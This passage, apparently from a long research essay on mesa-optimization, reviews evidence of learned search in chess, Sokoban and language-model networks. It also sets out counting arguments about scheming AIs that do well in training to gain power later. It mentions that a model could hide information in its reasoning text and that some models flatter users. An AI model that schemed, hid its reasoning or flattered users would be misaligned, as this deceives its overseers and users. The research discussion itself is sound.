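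| Player | Hand-written look-ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
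| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Adding a search to its value network, the part that judges positions, raised its rating by 440 points, equivalent to an expected score of about 93 per cent against the version without search. A network alone can therefore achieve much of what a search does, but searching during the game still helps a lot.

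The transformer receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also fail to finish games it is winning. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both may get the highest possible prediction, and the model may keep switching between plans. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose when the top five moves all looked almost certain to win, so the Lichess ratings depend slightly on an outside search. The much lower rating against programs may come from this problem, from differences between the two groups of players, or from occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit more effectively. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites the gap between the two ratings as a reason to call such networks masters and not grandmasters.

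The result shows that strong play doesn't require a hand-written look-ahead. It doesn't refute the 2019 guess about what happens inside the network, because the transformer could have learned to look ahead internally. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks. An experiment that varied the number of layers was inconclusive. Small models with about the same number of parameters solved 79.5 per cent of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32. If each extra layer let a network look further ahead, the scores might have risen more steadily, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have offset any gain.

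Hubinger and colleagues also had in mind a network that learns chess by reinforcement learning, whereas Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on billions of results from an earlier search, which makes it a clear case of amortised optimization. The same is true of later networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the part of a Leela network that suggests moves learns to match how often a tree search visited each move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one such network, with 15 layers, won all five games against a human rated above 2100 while choosing each move in a single pass. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela and also plays without tree search.

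*Beyond Search-Imitation* points out that imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, because players that search reach different positions from players that don't. The paper proposes training a Leela network further on the results of games the network plays against itself without searching. This is closer to the case in the 2019 guess, although the starting network has already learned from a search.

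### Would a controller be less worrying?

If networks mostly learn direct policies, they may contain few mesa-optimizers as the 2019 paper defines them. Demski has asked whether that would be very reassuring. The question is sometimes framed as mesa-search versus mesa-control. A mesa-controller is a learned algorithm that steers towards some outcome without searching. It seems less able to make long-term plans against its developers, because it doesn't compare plans using a model of the world. But it could still behave competently in new situations if it keeps adapting to what it observes, without any change to its parameters.

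An agent could also have the wrong target without searching. In the red-door example, a learned rule that turns the agent towards anything red would fail in the same way as a planner that aims for red things, at least in simple mazes. And a network can pick up a search's mistakes by copying its results. Vendrov doubted that AlphaZero's policy network was searching, but suggested that it might go wrong in similar ways because it had learned to imitate a search.

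Vendrov guessed that search is more brittle than control at a given level of ability, and more likely to generalize catastrophically, but that either could be lethal in a capable enough system. So rejecting premise 4 would remove one reason to expect a competent system with the wrong aim, but would not rule one out.

### Reasoning in text

Vendrov's limit on serial steps applies to a single pass through the network. A language model makes one pass for each token (a word or piece of a word), reading the text so far each time. Since 2022, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. With 50 steps per pass, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 50,000 steps in sequence.

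*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines the limit more precisely, as the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, this is at most 11,662 operations. The figure is much larger than Vendrov's 50 because each of his steps contains many basic operations. In a standard transformer, writing text is the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones, so any longer chain has to go through the text.

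They also cite a result from complexity theory that supports Vendrov's view of a single pass. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve certain planning problems in general, which suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning before it writes anything. But the result is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it sets no definite limit for any particular network.

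Written reasoning also relaxes the other constraints. The text can store intermediate results, and the same parameters run again for every token, so the model needs only one copy of a routine that it uses many times in sequence. Wentworth's argument about reuse, which Vendrov had accepted only for recurrent networks, therefore becomes relevant again. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues already expected the ability to save and recall information to favour mesa-optimization, because it gives a learned algorithm more time to finish its computations.

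Searching in text still takes computation. If a model used 20 tokens on each position, the 810,000 chess positions would take about 16 million tokens, while 400 positions would take 8,000. A model that searches in writing therefore has to be selective, as Wentworth expected. Even with room to search, a model may search badly. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, from April 2026, reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words, though developers have released stronger models since.

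A model that writes down several approaches, checks them and keeps the best is searching by either Vendrov's definition or Wentworth's. But it is an awkward example of mesa-optimization, because developers partly intend the search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training for reasoning rewards chains of thought that help solve difficult problems. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that developers increase the depth of computation by having models reason for longer in natural language.

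This kind of search gives little support to premise 4. Training rewards it for improving the answers, which fits the generalization argument, and it doesn't require a preference for short descriptions. The goal often comes from the user's request, so the ability to search doesn't show that the model has an objective of its own. Because the search takes place in text, people can read at least some of it. Millidge warned that this might not always hold, since a model could in principle hide information in its wording for later passes.

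Other designs would raise the limit without any text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of words. With 1,000 such steps, a latent-reasoning model's longest unreadable chain would be about 1,000 times as long as in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues use a measure of depth similar to Brown-Cohen and colleagues'. They find that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Vendrov's limit on a single pass therefore seems to have changed much less than the number of passes a model can make before it answers.

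## Evidence of optimization inside trained networks

A limit on serial steps constrains internal search but doesn't rule it out, so researchers have looked for it inside trained networks. Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer compares options using an objective it represents. One test of whether a network represents an objective is whether someone could replace that objective with a different one and leave the rest of the search intact. It also matters whether the search came from ordinary training or researchers chose a task, architecture or data set that made it likely.

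### Agents that learn to learn

In 2018, Wang, Botvinick and colleagues reported agents that kept learning after their parameters had stopped changing. Each agent was a recurrent network, which carries internal activity forward from one step to the next, and it received its own past actions and rewards as inputs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the agents on series of related problems, such as choosing between levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. Given new levers, a trained agent tried them and then settled on the better one. The researchers concluded that one learning algorithm had produced another, which ran in the network's activity. Hubinger and colleagues thought this work and a similar OpenAI project had come closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other research at the time.

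When alignment researchers later discussed the result, one critic argued that it should not have been surprising. An agent can't know which lever is better without trying them, so any good policy for this task must depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning often finds good policies for simple tasks.

Suppose one lever pays out on 75 per cent of pulls and the other on 25 per cent, with the better lever chosen at random before each game. An agent that ignores its past rewards will win 50 per cent of the time. An agent that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss will pull the better lever 75 per cent of the time from its second pull onwards, and win 62.5 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps a tally for each lever and mostly pulls the one with the better record can get close to 75 per cent. The last two agents both adapt to each game, but only the one with the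 tally compares the levers. However, an agent with a large enough set of fixed responses to past rewards could make exactly the same choices as the one with the tally, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play.

Defenders of the result pointed to agents that quickly found their way out of unfamiliar mazes, which seems hard to do without some kind of search. They also cited an experiment designed to detect look-ahead planning, which suggested that the agent planned ahead. The critic answered that behaviour alone couldn't settle the question, and one of the 2019 paper's authors agreed that the result said little about the network's internal structure. These experiments therefore show that a network can adapt without changing its parameters, but not that it compares options or represents an objective. The researchers had given the agents related tasks and a record of past rewards,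 which made learning within a game useful and possible.

### Gradient steps inside a transformer

In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained transformers to continue simple sequences, then examined their internal structure to work out how they made predictions. They found that the networks ran a form of gradient descent within a single forward pass. On their account, the network constructs a learning objective from its input and then optimizes it. The researchers could reuse the same learned algorithm for a different kind of task, in which the network had to learn a rule from a few labelled examples.

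A small calculation shows how a transformer can do this. Suppose the input contains two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and the network has to say what goes with 3. One method is to fit a rule of the form y = wx by gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from w = 0. Each step changes w by

η Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)

With a learning rate η of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 to w, so the answer for an input of 3 is 3. The next two steps bring w to 1.5 and 1.75, and further steps take it towards 2, which gives the correct answer, 6.

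The answer after one step is also η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × 3). This is η times a weighted sum of the examples' y values, where each weight is the example's x times the new x, 3. Attention layers combine information from different positions in a transformer's input, and a simplified attention layer computes this kind of weighted sum. One layer can therefore carry out one gradient step, and a stack of layers can carry out several.

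Critics objected that such a network isn't an optimizer in the relevant sense. A general program for gradient descent accepts any loss function and works out its slope. The attention layer computes only one formula, which happens to match the slope of the squared error. To minimize the absolute error instead, its first step would have to be η Σ xᵢ, or 0.3, because only the sign of each error would count. Nothing in the layer represents the loss, so this change would require replacing the formula. The critics added that if a fixed formula counts as an optimizer, so does every program, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

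One defender replied that the network reduces a particular loss step by step, and that people call the training process an optimizer for the same reason. Another accepted that an optimizer should be able to pursue different objectives, but asked how different they had to be, and neither side had a clear cutoff. A network might, for example, switch between three losses depending on its prompt, or contain one parameter that an engineer could change to select another loss.

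The critics' requirement seems right for premise 4, which describes an optimizer and an objective as separate parts. These transformers can take in new data, but the form of the objective is fixed. They also improve a single estimate instead of comparing several, so the dispute over whether gradient descent is a search also applies inside the network. The researchers chose simple tasks that a single short algorithm can solve. Fitting a line to examples is also very different from pursuing an outcome in the world, the behavior that makes mesa-optimizers a safety concern.

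### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test because strong play doesn't reduce to one known formula. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chose each move in a single pass. The network has separate internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine the numbers for the squares involved in future moves. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, all of which this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

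The researchers tested which squares mattered by running the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copying the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this made the right move much less likely, the square must have held information the network used to choose the move. In layer 10, copying the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting a 50 per cent chance of the right move to 13 per cent. For the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle, the average effect was equivalent to cutting it from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

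Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in that component to zero cut the odds of the right move by more than three quarters. A simple classifier could predict from the network's activations where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

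This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in some difficult positions. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each position, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

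Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles where the network gave two first moves about equal chances. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Some of this is automatic, because the move probabilities add up to one, so lowering one raises the others. The more informative result is that information about later moves affected the first-move choice for both lines in the same position. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. The network relied on different components depending on which squares the moves shared and whether they led to checkmate. Cruz concluded that the experiments couldn't settle whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

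Even if the network does look ahead, its output may not follow the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* fed each layer's activations from the same Leela network into the part that chooses the move. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. Repeating the earlier tests on 8,648 such cases still showed signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker ones. In 68.3 per cent of these cases the network's final choice was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, while most of the correct moves were checks or captures.

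The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move in these positions, so the training objective doesn't explain the errors. The positions most likely never came up in training, so the network may have been applying a preference that works well in ordinary games but fails in these cases.

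Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. A network that picked the move with the best estimated result would have solved nearly all of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore seems to be only one of several influences on Leela's move, which is a rather poor fit for premise 4's picture of an optimizer with an objective. Changing the weight on threats altered the network's style of play, but nobody has shown that one could give its look-ahead a different goal, such as losing quickly. Leela also learned by imitating the results of a search, so its look-ahead didn't arise from reward alone.

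### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that DeepMind researchers designed in 2019. The network learned from rewards for solving levels, without a simulator, a planning procedure or examples from a search. It runs its three layers three times before each action.

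Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

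To check that these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the path to take. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent when they made random changes of similar size. In levels where the agent chose which way to push a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

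However, a plan doesn't have to come from a search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In a network of the same design, they could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before a push, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours, as if it were using the extra computing time. But the researchers couldn't find a representation of each plan's value in the network, and extra thinking time didn't help most on the levels that took the search algorithm A\* more work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

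A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism that looks much more like search. The network stores its plan in sets of numbers. Each set represents one direction of movement and has a number for every square of the grid. A high number means that a box on that square should move in that direction. Erasing the long-term information in 59 of these sets lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 sets that didn't hold the plan.

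The network extends a path one square at a time from each end. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and remove it, so another can replace it. If two paths are open to the same box, the one with the higher number at that square suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active. So the network does compare options, but these are pieces of paths at particular squares. The 2024 study looked for a value for each whole plan, which may be why it found none.

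Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this work that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They treat the numbers along a path as a kind of learned value that differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers don't fall as a path gets longer. The network tends to pick shorter paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

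The evidence that the network has a mesa-objective is weaker than the evidence that it compares alternatives. The network plans towards targets wherever they appear, but the researchers didn't test whether its planner could pursue another kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets. Its tendency to choose short paths also comes from how the planner works, not from a separate objective that rewards them. It may therefore be hard to separate an optimizer from its objective, even in one of the best-understood examples.

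The network's design also helped. Its internal grid matches the game's, and it reuses the same parameters on every pass through its layers. Vendrov accepted that a reusable planner could save space when parameters are reused this way. Recurrence may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues each found signs of planning in a network without it. But Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

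### Looking ahead in language models

A language model could also look ahead by preparing for later words before it writes the next one. In 2023, Pal and colleagues showed that one can partly predict later words from a model's internal activity at an earlier position. Jenner and colleagues point out that this work didn't focus on whether the information about later words influences the next word, and it might not. A model that has just read "once" and is about to write "upon" may also carry information about "time" simply because the three words usually occur together.

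Testing for influence requires changing the model's activity and seeing whether its output changes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used such experiments to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such explanations hold only for the prompt under study, whereas their analysis of the Sokoban network's parameters applies to every input. So evidence that a language model plans in one setting doesn't show how often it plans, or whether it uses the same planner elsewhere. Language models can also override their intermediate results, as Leela does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites studies in which a language model's middle layers contained a correct answer, but later layers replaced it with one that matched false examples or flattered the user.

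### Teaching a transformer to optimize

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how well a network optimizes when trained to. They used a hand-written optimizer to produce 20,000 paths, each 4,096 steps long, towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position, with all numbers written as digits. Finally, they ran each transformer for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, feeding its outputs back in.

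They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose the target is 0. If two runs both end at 3, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 0. If one ends at 3 and the other at −3, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 9. The average squared error is 9 in both cases, but only the first pair looks like consistent pursuit of a wrong target.

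Bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same is true of more capable systems, their failures may look more like accidents than like competent pursuit of a different goal. Hägele and colleagues also found that the errors of several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, became less consistent on questions that took them longer to reason through. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

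The transformer experiment provides no evidence that optimization arises spontaneously, because every training example was a step taken by an optimizer. It also provides little evidence about premise 5. All the examples led towards the correct target, so the network had no proxy to learn instead, and Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to dominate when the training objective is badly specified. The function never changed, so a network could succeed by learning a fixed rule from positions to steps. The objection to calling von Oswald and colleagues' transformers optimizers therefore applies here too, and Hägele and colleagues did not examine what the networks computed internally.

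They also give a general reason to doubt that networks will become optimizers. Among all systems that change over time, those that optimize a fixed loss form a set of measure zero, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. But if this argument is about exact optimizers, it would also cast doubt on results that training does achieve. In the one-parameter network, the solutions with w exactly equal to 3 also have measure zero, yet training gets as close to 3 as anyone could want. Whether networks become optimizers depends on how much of parameter space produces something close to an optimizer, and how easily training gets there.

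### From a planner back to premise 4

| Network | Compares options? | Objective that could be changed? | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent agents choosing levers | Unknown | Unknown | Reward, on tasks chosen to require learning |
| Transformers that learn from examples in their input | No, they improve one estimate | Only the data, as far as anyone has shown | Simple prediction tasks |
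| Leela | Some evidence for two lines of play | Not shown | Imitation of a search's results |
| Sokoban agents | Yes, between pieces of paths | Only the position of the targets | Reward, with a well-suited architecture |
| Transformers taught to optimize | Not examined | No | Imitation of an optimizer's steps |

The Sokoban agents give premise 4 its best support. They show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner that compares options, even when the reward doesn't depend directly on planning. The planner also seems compact, because the network applies the same few rules for extending a path at every square. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the parameters for these rules by 1.4, and the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. A list of memorized solutions wouldn't work on a larger board. Leela offers weaker support,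 because its look-ahead competes with other learned preferences and was learned by imitating a search.

However, premise 4 is about description length, and none of these studies measured the length of the planner's description or compared it with that of the shortest set of heuristics that plays equally well. The generalization argument could also explain the Sokoban result without any preference for short descriptions. Training used 900,000 different levels, so a network that plans could score higher than one that relies on memory.

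Finding a planner also doesn't tell us how training produced it. On the search reading, the network has a planner because planners are compact and score well, while on the local-adjustment reading, the planner developed through a series of small improvements. Small improvements are plausible in Sokoban, since a rule that extends a path by one square already helps with boxes close to their targets, and longer paths can develop later. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps of early training, and the copies with clearer plans also gained more from extra thinking time. This is consistent with gradual growth, which the search reading also allows.

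Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts. This suggests that the outcome doesn't depend much on chance, as the search reading would predict. But a local process can also reach the same result from many starting points. A better test would keep the architecture and final training data the same and vary what the networks learned earlier. If some networks became planners and others learned equally successful heuristics, then earlier learning would affect which algorithm training produces. If they all became planners, the search reading would predict the result well, even though gradient descent adjusted only one network in each run.

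## Where a learned objective comes from

The Sokoban agents plan routes to targets, but nobody has found an objective inside them that could be replaced with a different one. Premise 5 is about networks that do have such an objective. According to this premise, many objectives score equally well in training, and most of them differ from the base objective. The argument's warning depends on this last step.

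### Objectives that earn the same score

Hubinger and colleagues write the problem as one optimization nested inside another:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, and E is an average over the situations in training. The first expression describes the base optimizer, which picks the parameters θ whose policy π does best by the base objective, O_base. The second describes the mesa-optimizer, which follows whichever policy does best by its mesa-objective, O_mesa, which is determined by θ. The mesa-objective affects the base objective's score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training get the same score.

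In the red-door example, the training data can't show whether doors or red things matter. The 2019 paper gives another example in which the data do contain the answer. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can. Anyone studying the records could work out that the lamp earns the reward, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press. But training scores what a network does, and these two do the same thing. To tell them apart, developers would need situations in which the two objectives lead to different actions, such as a room where the button is broken and a switch works the lamp.

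### Why a proxy might have an advantage

If the scores are equal, something else must determine which objective the network learns. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect a proxy, an objective that correlates with the base objective in training but can diverge from it elsewhere.

One reason a model might learn a proxy is that the proxy can be simpler than the base objective. Many objectives fit the training data without matching the base objective in general, and some of them probably have shorter descriptions. For early humans to care about spreading their genes, their brains would have needed a built-in model of DNA, because nothing they saw or heard revealed that it existed. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to the senses. This reason relies on premise 3, so it is only as strong as the evidence that training favours short descriptions.

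The other reason is that a proxy saves computation. A child who cared only about having descendants would need to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. It is much easier to dislike pain. Training can build such connections into the mesa-objective in advance. Suppose a planner has 1,000 units of computation, and judging a plan takes one unit by the proxy but ten by the base objective, because the plan's effects must be traced further. The planner can consider 1,000 plans by the proxy but only 100 by the base objective, so using a slightly inaccurate proxy might still lead to a higher score on the base objective.

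This second reason doesn't depend on a preference for short descriptions. Because it concerns the score, it could apply on either reading of training. It also complicates the possible remedy of penalizing running time, which might make mesa-optimizers less common but would make any that did arise more likely to pursue proxies.

The same paper uses cleaning robots to illustrate the danger. A robot that aims to sweep dusty floors will clean well in training, but if it can, it will scatter the dust again so that it has more to sweep. A robot that aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust will also clean well in training, but if it finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil.

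### Counting the objectives

The 2019 paper also argues that if many objectives fit the training data equally well, most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have a wrong one, because the wrong objectives that fit outnumber the right one.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger similarly counts the ways a network could come to behave as its developers want, using an analogy to Christianity. A network like Christ has the developers' values built in, which can happen in essentially only one way. A network like Martin Luther gets the values by consulting a source, as Luther consulted the Bible, and it can point to the source in several ways. A network like Blaise Pascal behaves well because doing so serves some purpose of its own, and a huge number of purposes would lead to the same behavior.

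In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that does well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each training episode. A model that isn't a schemer has to value gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now. The argument is that scheming is more likely because more goals lead to it than to honest coin collecting.

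Carlsmith's count differs from the 2019 count in what varied training data can prevent. Adding mazes with blue doors can rule out the goal of reaching red things, but it can't rule out the goal of making paperclips in the same way, because a competent schemer would behave well in every training maze. But Carlsmith's count applies only to a model that understands its training and plans far ahead, whereas a very simple network could learn to chase red things.

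Carlsmith himself doesn't accept that training is more likely to produce one class of model just because that class has more members. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant. Training could likewise be biased toward a class of model with few members.

Carlsmith also notes that large ratios can be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. This works only if training can distinguish schemers from other models. If they behaved identically and ran equally fast, a million steps might do nothing to separate them. He thinks the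 extra reasoning involved in scheming could distinguish them.

He is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

### A parody about addition

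Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to answer unseen questions correctly, while one that only memorizes can answer them in any way. By this reasoning, there are more ways to memorize than to generalize, so training should produce networks that fail on new data.

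They illustrate this with a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10⁴³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁸²⁸ possible functions from pairs to sums. The training set had 992 problems. About 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions answer all of them correctly. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get about one in 20,000 unseen problems right, but real networks do far better.

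Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. On a task with two possible answers, these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on the test, compared with 98.5 per cent for ordinary training. The bad networks were often close in parameter space to the good ones.

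Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument for scheming fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They conclude that there is little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That estimate needs more support than their parody of the counting argument provides, since showing that an argument is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is unlikely.

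*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about indifference with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Choosing the line's two endpoints at random gives a probability of one third. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line at right angles to it gives one half, and choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

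A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space, so the choice of space hardly matters. The post's author replied that perhaps only a vanishingly small share of the DNA sequences that produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but considers that evidence weaker the further the count is from how training works.

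### Counting networks instead of functions

Hubinger objected that the parody should count programs rather than functions, because far more programs compute a simple function than a complicated one. Weighting each function by the number of ways to produce it, as in the parameter volume argument, correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

His objection defends the counting argument against the parody, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the weights. One commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60 per cent. Steven Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same argument. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that names a particular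 goal, and whatever fills the blank will probably be a goal nobody wanted.

Suppose a network stores its goal in 100 bits, and every setting of those bits gives a goal that would lead it to scheme. Each goal takes up a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of the settings, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals, so the two factors cancel. If the reasoning from the goal to good behaviour in training takes R bits to specify, schemers have a volume of 2⁻ᴿ. A network that pursues a good training score directly doesn't need that reasoning, but it has to store a description of what counts as a good score. If that description takes S bits, these networks have a volume of 2⁻ˢ. Which kind of network has more volume therefore depends only on R and S.

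In an online exchange about Carlsmith's report, a critic and Hubinger disagreed over roughly this comparison. The critic imagined an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, erases it and then draws the picture the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but drawing and erasing one takes parameters that could otherwise have any value, so generators without hidden llamas are more common. The critic thought a hidden goal would be a similarly unnecessary extra. Hubinger replied that working out how to do well in training is hard, and a schemer can derive the answer from its goal and its knowledge of the world, whereas a network that pursues the score directly needs much of that answer built in.

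If R is 300 and S is 200, direct score-seekers are 2¹⁰⁰ times as common as schemers. Swapping the values makes schemers more common by the same factor. Nobody has measured either number in a real network. Hubinger noted that a network that pursued the score directly wouldn't necessarily be what developers want either.

### Is there an objective to count?

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network will have a goal stored separately from the rest of its workings. They think a network learns many context-dependent habits, and that people describe it as having a goal when that summarizes its behaviour well. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small black dots catch the same flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that a frog's aim isn't precise enough to distinguish flies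 from dots, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

This makes it harder to say what we are counting when we count goals, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A frog in a room with drifting black dots and no flies will either snap or not, regardless of what we think its aims are. Several readers similarly complained that the situations a system is likely to face after training may differ from those in training. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and believe the flight will take them.

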